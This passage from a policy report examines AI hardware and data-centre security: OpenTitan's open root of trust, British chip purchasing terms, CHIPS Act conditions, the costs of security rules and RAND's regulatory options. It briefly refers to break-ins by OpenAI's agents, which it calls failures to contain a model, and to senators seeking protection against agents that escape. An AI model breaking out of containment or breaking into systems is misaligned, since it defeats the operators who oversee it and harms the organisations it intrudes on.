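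Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* points out that hardware needs specialised physical testing as well as a review of its design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how the German institute opened OpenTitan chips with chemicals and precise milling, located the important components by the faint light they emit, and set up lasers to cause faults. lowRISC provided expertise and special firmware, and Fraunhofer has since joined the project as a partner. A cautious government might want another laboratory to repeat the tests, which is possible because the test software is open too.

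An open design makes it easier to look for a hardware trojan in the plans, but helps less against one that a factory added. The final layout of a chip usually includes the factory's confidential building blocks, so an inspector may be unable to publish or even obtain the exact pattern to compare with the silicon. A manufacturer could also add closed parts around the open design, or keep a copy of the keys it puts into each chip.

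Attackers can also read an open design and may find a mistake first. This is a real risk when few people are looking for mistakes, but a good root of trust should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the keys. Closed designs, such as AMD's Security Processor, have also had serious flaws.

An open root of trust on the server's main board could check the server's firmware and refuse to release a key if something had changed, but it would not make the server's other components open to inspection. An Nvidia accelerator, for example, would still rely on Nvidia's own closed root of trust. Even so, getting one important component that it can inspect is a sensible first step for a government that cannot make leading accelerators.

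### Do Britain's purchases ask for security?

The final evaluation of Digital Security by Design recommended that the government create demand through standards and its own purchases. The AI Hardware Plan says that government buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance. So far, the published terms are much more specific about performance.

| Programme | Published security terms | Published score or weight for security |
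|---|---|---|
| Contracts for British AI chips | None found in the plan or the announcements | None |
| Site for the £750 million supercomputer | Two certifications and a tailored government security profile | None |
| Scaling Inference Lab | None found; the published tests concern performance | None |
| US CHIPS Act factory grants | Plans for supply chain risks; limits on expansion in China | Shared with economic security |

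The chip contracts may contain security terms that ministers haven't announced. They ought to, because many users will share the chips. A buyer could reasonably ask how a chip separates one user's data from another's, whether it accepts only signed firmware and whether its memory corrects errors. If the contracts don't cover these points, the government can still raise them in its next purchase, £250 million of specialised chips.

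Officials have said more about the building. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked possible hosts about ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus, a British test of basic defences. It will also consider whether they can meet an enhanced version of the Cyber Assessment Framework, the government's method for judging essential services. The enhanced version is for supercomputers and covers access, monitoring, staff training and plans for responding to an attack.

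These are useful requirements for a research centre, although none involves testing the chips. At this stage they were only considerations, without pass marks or weights. Applicants had 250 words in total to describe the site's cooling, network, building management, security and resilience, which left perhaps 50 for security. Officials said they might ask for more detail later, so the final competition could be stricter.

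The government has published nothing to suggest that engineers at the Scaling Inference Lab try to attack the hardware. A start-up could therefore receive an excellent report on speed and energy use even if its firmware accepts unsigned updates. The Secure Hardware Lab could run the missing security tests, but the December announcement does not connect the two labs.

### What the CHIPS Act asks for

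The American CHIPS Act attaches security conditions to its factory grants. Applicants must have a plan for security risks in their supply chain, including risks to confidentiality and integrity, and must describe any policies they have against counterfeit chips. Companies that accept the money also face ten-year limits on expanding chip production in China. In the main 2023 competition, the Commerce Department gave its economic and national security goals more weight than any other criterion.

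"National security" here largely means making more chips in the United States, so this approach may not be as much stronger than the British one as it looks. A factory can meet that goal even if its chips have no root of trust and poorly protected memory. The conditions protect the supply of chips, and to some extent the factory, more than they protect the person who later runs an AI model on those chips.

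Newer research awards can carry detailed conditions. In *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, Ivezic (2026) found that three quantum computing companies gave the government shares worth their full $100 million awards at signing, while about half the cash depended on milestones. The programme is still making awards, including up to $38 million for Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). An agency that already releases money in stages could make one payment depend on an independent security test.

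The Pentagon pays for security research more directly through its Trusted and Assured Microelectronics programme. One recipient, the chip technology company Arteris, won money to extend its work on security in the hardware design supply chain, according to Design & Reuse's *Arteris Wins Funding to Expand Hardware Design Supply Chain Security Assurance*. Such funding is closer to what Britain wants from its £18 million programme, but the American programme serves defence buyers, who can refuse a chip that fails their checks.

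## Do security requirements slow hardware innovation, and who should pay for them?

Security requirements can slow a chip company down, especially a small one, but meeting them can also win customers who would otherwise not trust its product. The effect depends largely on how early the designers learn of a requirement and whether anyone will pay extra for a chip that meets it.

### Chip area, delay and paperwork

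Circuits that encrypt memory or correct errors take up chip space that designers could use for arithmetic. They also use power and need testing. Protections already on the market can reduce an accelerator's output, although better software recovers much of the loss.

Delay may cost a start-up more than the security circuits do. Suppose it employs 100 engineers at £150,000 a year each, and its chip would earn £100 million over two years before rivals overtake it. Three extra months of security work would cost £3.75 million in salaries. If the work delays the launch by three months and the rivals still arrive on time, the company also loses an eighth of its sales, or £12.5 million. It could avoid most of that loss by doing the security work alongside the rest of the design, but only if it knows the requirements at the start.

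Certification favours large companies because its cost, like that of designing a chip, is largely fixed. A £5 million certificate adds £5 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, and £5,000 if it sells a thousand. There is some evidence of this effect in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reports that many American businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for defence contracts as a significant barrier. Some have given up defence work or never tried for it.

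Slow approval can even make security worse. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies responded by using services it had not authorised.

Rules can also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues recount that the US government went more than a decade without revising its cyber security guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and some plants no longer found it relevant. This is a particular problem for chips because designers fix some security features in the silicon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency called for immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards. If a chip's permanent start-up instructions accept only one kind of digital signature, its owner may be unable to switch to a better one.

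A regulator can reduce this risk by specifying a result, such as "reject firmware that the manufacturer has not approved", and letting companies choose the method. But each company then has to work out what is good enough. Small American health care providers had trouble with the risk assessments that a flexible rule required, so flexibility doesn't always help a start-up.

### When security helps a chip sell

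Some customers can buy only secure chips. The UK government notes that some defence uses require hardware that meets exacting standards of national control and assurance, and it sees this as an opportunity for British companies. A start-up that cannot match Nvidia's prices might still win a defence contract. Banks and hospitals that want to hide their data from an AI provider are another possible market.

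Demand for security does not always arise on its own, as CHERI's slow adoption shows. A public buyer can help by asking for security before the chips exist. Several start-ups designing for the same requirement could then share tools or an open root of trust. An advance market commitment works similarly if its specification covers security as well as speed.

Designing security into a chip early also costs less than fixing it later. Software updates cannot fully fix some hardware weaknesses, such as those behind *TEE.fail* and *GPUThor*. Replacing 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost an operator $300 million, at least three times the cost of designing a leading-edge chip. Most operators would probably keep the flawed chips and accept the risk.

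Security requirements slow hardware innovation most when they are detailed and arrive after designers have made their main choices. A buyer who publishes a few clear requirements two or three years ahead does much less harm.

### Why developers spend too little on security

Suppose a security measure costs an AI developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals its best model from 12% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $300 million and everyone else $1.2 billion, perhaps because the thief uses the model to break into other companies. The measure's yearly benefit is:

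to the developer: 0.10 × $300 million = $30 million

to everyone: 0.10 × $1.5 billion = $150 million

A developer that considers only its own losses will not buy the measure, although it is worth three times its price to society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies generally have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A stolen model could easily cause all three kinds of harm.

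Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends two months rebuilding its network may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading AI companies who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they didn't want to slow progress. Developers do have their own reasons to protect their models, but in the example those reasons are worth $30 million a year, less than the measure costs.

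Buyers also cannot easily tell a secure developer from a careless one, so secure developers struggle to charge more. Even specialists have only partial information. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and confidentiality agreements limited what METR's researchers could say afterwards.

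Governments have four main ways to correct these problems.

| Problem | Subsidy | Standard | Liability rule | Purchase contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the harm falls on others | Corrects it if large enough | Corrects it if strict enough | Corrects it only if victims can trace the harm and prove fault | Covers mainly the buyer's own losses |
| Rivals gain by moving faster | Pays for equipment, but rarely for lost time | Corrects it among the developers it covers | Helps if all rivals face the same risk of being sued | Little effect on rivals that sell elsewhere |
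| Buyers cannot see how secure a system is | Little effect | Corrects it if independent inspectors publish results | Little effect until something goes wrong | Corrects it for a buyer who can inspect |

In the example, a subsidy of just over $20 million a year would be enough to make the developer buy the measure. But officials would not know that figure, and the developer would have a reason to exaggerate it. A standard would make the developer pay the full $50 million, some of which it would pass on to customers.

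Liability could make the developer take the whole $1.5 billion into account, but it works badly for stolen weights because the theft may go unnoticed for years and the thief may be a foreign intelligence service. A developer that fears lawsuits may also be slower to admit a break-in. Senate negotiators have nevertheless proposed a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Courts would find such a duty easier to apply if a technical standard described reasonable care.

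Economists disagree about whether a weak standard is better than none. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of AI supply chains, contrasts its results with an earlier model in which weak safety rules backfired. The newer model, which includes bargaining and competition between the companies that use AI, does not show this effect. Both models concern safety investment in general, so they are only a rough guide to spending to prevent theft.

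### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues studied how the US government could get AI developers to adopt stronger security. They reviewed seven American security schemes, in areas such as nuclear power, chemicals and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security. They rated four options on how much security each would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how little it would burden industry. The last column of the table reverses the third rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

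| Option | Who would have to comply | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
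| Self-regulation, with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one option over the others. They think government enforcement may be justified if officials believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but lighter options may be enough if officials see the risk as more moderate. They warn that overly strict rules could limit innovation, keep small companies out of the market and give an advantage to foreign competitors, such as those in China, that may face looser rules.

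To limit how much security requirements slow innovation, one example of a government scheme bases them on the amount of computation used to train a model. The strictest tier starts above 10^26 operations, while developers below 10^23 mostly certify themselves. This spares small companies, but computation is an imperfect measure of danger. A developer that copied a leading model's abilities through distillation might need far less computation and fall into a lower tier.

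The example fines start at $10 million for a critical violation and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days, while one with revenue of $50 million would pay at most $1 million. The cap protects small companies, but the fine itself would do little to deter a small developer with a dangerous model, though the regulator could still suspend its operations.

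Government enforcement gets the highest rating for security, even though the example aims at roughly SL3 and SL4 on RAND's own scale. The top tier of the federal authorisation scheme calls for the equivalent of SL5, but only for models that handle the most secret data. The government standard would therefore cover many more developers, but at a lower level of security than the purchasing scheme would require of a few.

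Experience with the older schemes supports independent inspection more clearly than it does any one option. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own cyber security. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found basics such as multifactor login missing. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Inspectors also need enough staff, and the office that enforces American health data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches rose sharply.

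The electricity industry's experience weakens the case for voluntary certification. Its reliability body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow the rules. The body asked Congress for legal powers and received them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the history of the American grid.

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish which schemes produced the best security, because little data is public. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their ratings are therefore informed judgements rather than measurements. Because they studied AI developers rather than chip makers, they do not show how long a security rule would delay a new accelerator. A rule for developers would mostly affect chips indirectly, through what developers order.

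The interviews also ended in March 2025, when there was little precedent for serious public harm from an AI company's poor security. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents have since provided some. Those were failures to contain a model rather than thefts of one, but they make lighter options harder to defend.

### Do mixed chips make a system safer?

The British government wants more suppliers for its AI infrastructure, partly because the supply of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. If one supplier to its planned mixed-chip supercomputer failed or lost an export licence, part of the machine could keep running.

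Every new kind of chip also brings its own firmware and drivers, and more software versions for customers to check. Researchers have spent years attacking Nvidia's accelerators, while a start-up's chip may have no known flaws only because nobody outside the company has looked for them.

A simple calculation shows why both effects are real. Suppose a machine uses chips from four suppliers, and each type has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker can use this year. If the flaws are independent, the chances are:

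at least one type is vulnerable: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

all four types are vulnerable: 0.1⁴ = 0.01%

Using several types of chip makes it harder to shut down the whole machine, because an attacker needs a flaw in every type. But if every type holds a copy of the same model, a thief needs a flaw in only one, and the variety more than triples the risk of theft. The operator can bring that risk back to 10% by keeping the model on one type of chip and separating that part of the network from the rest.

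When two security products are used in series, like the paired encryption devices in the SL5 draft, an attacker must defeat both, whereas defeating either is enough when they are used side by side. If each device independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, an attacker has only a 1% chance of being able to read the traffic. For hardware in general, Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base only "where feasible".

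All these figures are based on the assumption that suppliers make different mistakes, and attacks on today's chips give mixed evidence for it. *GPUThor* affected only some of Nvidia's products, so an operator that also had unaffected ones could have moved its work to them. But Intel and AMD processors shared the weakness behind *TEE.fail*, so buying from both companies would not have helped.

Suppliers may also share parts. Two servers with different brand names can run the same management software, and rival chip designers often use the same factory. A buyer who wants diversity has to check the components as well as the brands. It would make sense to keep the British supercomputer's most sensitive work off the new chips until independent testers have attacked them and published the results.

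### The White House and its critics

Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, wants companies to stop seeing security as a barrier. In March 2026 he called it "a fundamental piece of the ability to scale" AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He also argued that cheap Chinese equipment "comes with a giant back-end bill" because it is insecure. His view is plausible for the customers described earlier, but he was describing a goal, and his reported remarks include no figures on sales or deployment.

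Cairncross does not think this justifies detailed rules. In August he warned that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CIO Dive (2026). That might be true of a list of approved software versions, but a rule against keeping model weights on laptops would last for years. He made a more serious objection in October, reported by Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*. He argued that once a government starts to control a technology directly, it tends to keep adjusting the controls, and this is difficult to reverse.

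Companies often object to overlapping rules rather than to security itself. R Street's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official* describes fragmented cyber security requirements as a persistent problem, and supports simplifying them while keeping good baseline standards. A chip company that had to pass one test for the Pentagon, another for civilian agencies and a third in Britain would spend a lot of money proving the same thing. Governments could remove much of this duplication without lowering the standard by accepting each other's results.

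Supporters of binding rules do not trust companies to set their own. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a US group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Johnson reports that in October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for federal standards to cover the places where developers build, train and test advanced AI, including protection against agents that escape.

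By December, Congress had three serious bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A White House task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration is therefore more willing to direct companies than Cairncross's speeches suggest. However, approving a model for release does not better protect the data centre that holds it from theft.

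### Dividing the bill

Developers should pay for ordinary precautions, and a standard is the simplest way to make sure they all do. The $50 million measure in the earlier example would cost about 5% of a $1 billion training run. If every large developer had to buy it, the expense wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. Customers who want extra privacy can pay more for it, as they already do for confidential AI services.

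The case for public money is strongest where a company faces a threat from a foreign state and most of the benefit of protection goes to others. Gekker and colleagues include public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially, and the specialists they consulted ranked public-private partnerships for AI security sixth in importance. Some of the authors could profit from such spending, so governments should prefer to fund things anyone can use, such as open designs and published test methods, rather than secure facilities for a single developer.

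Governments should probably also pay to test start-ups' chips, because a fixed fee hurts small companies most. At the £5 million assumed earlier, certifying one chip from each of the three British companies with purchase contracts would cost £15 million. That would use up most of the Hardware Security R&D Programme's £18 million, but it is only about a tenth of what the government has agreed to spend on the chips.
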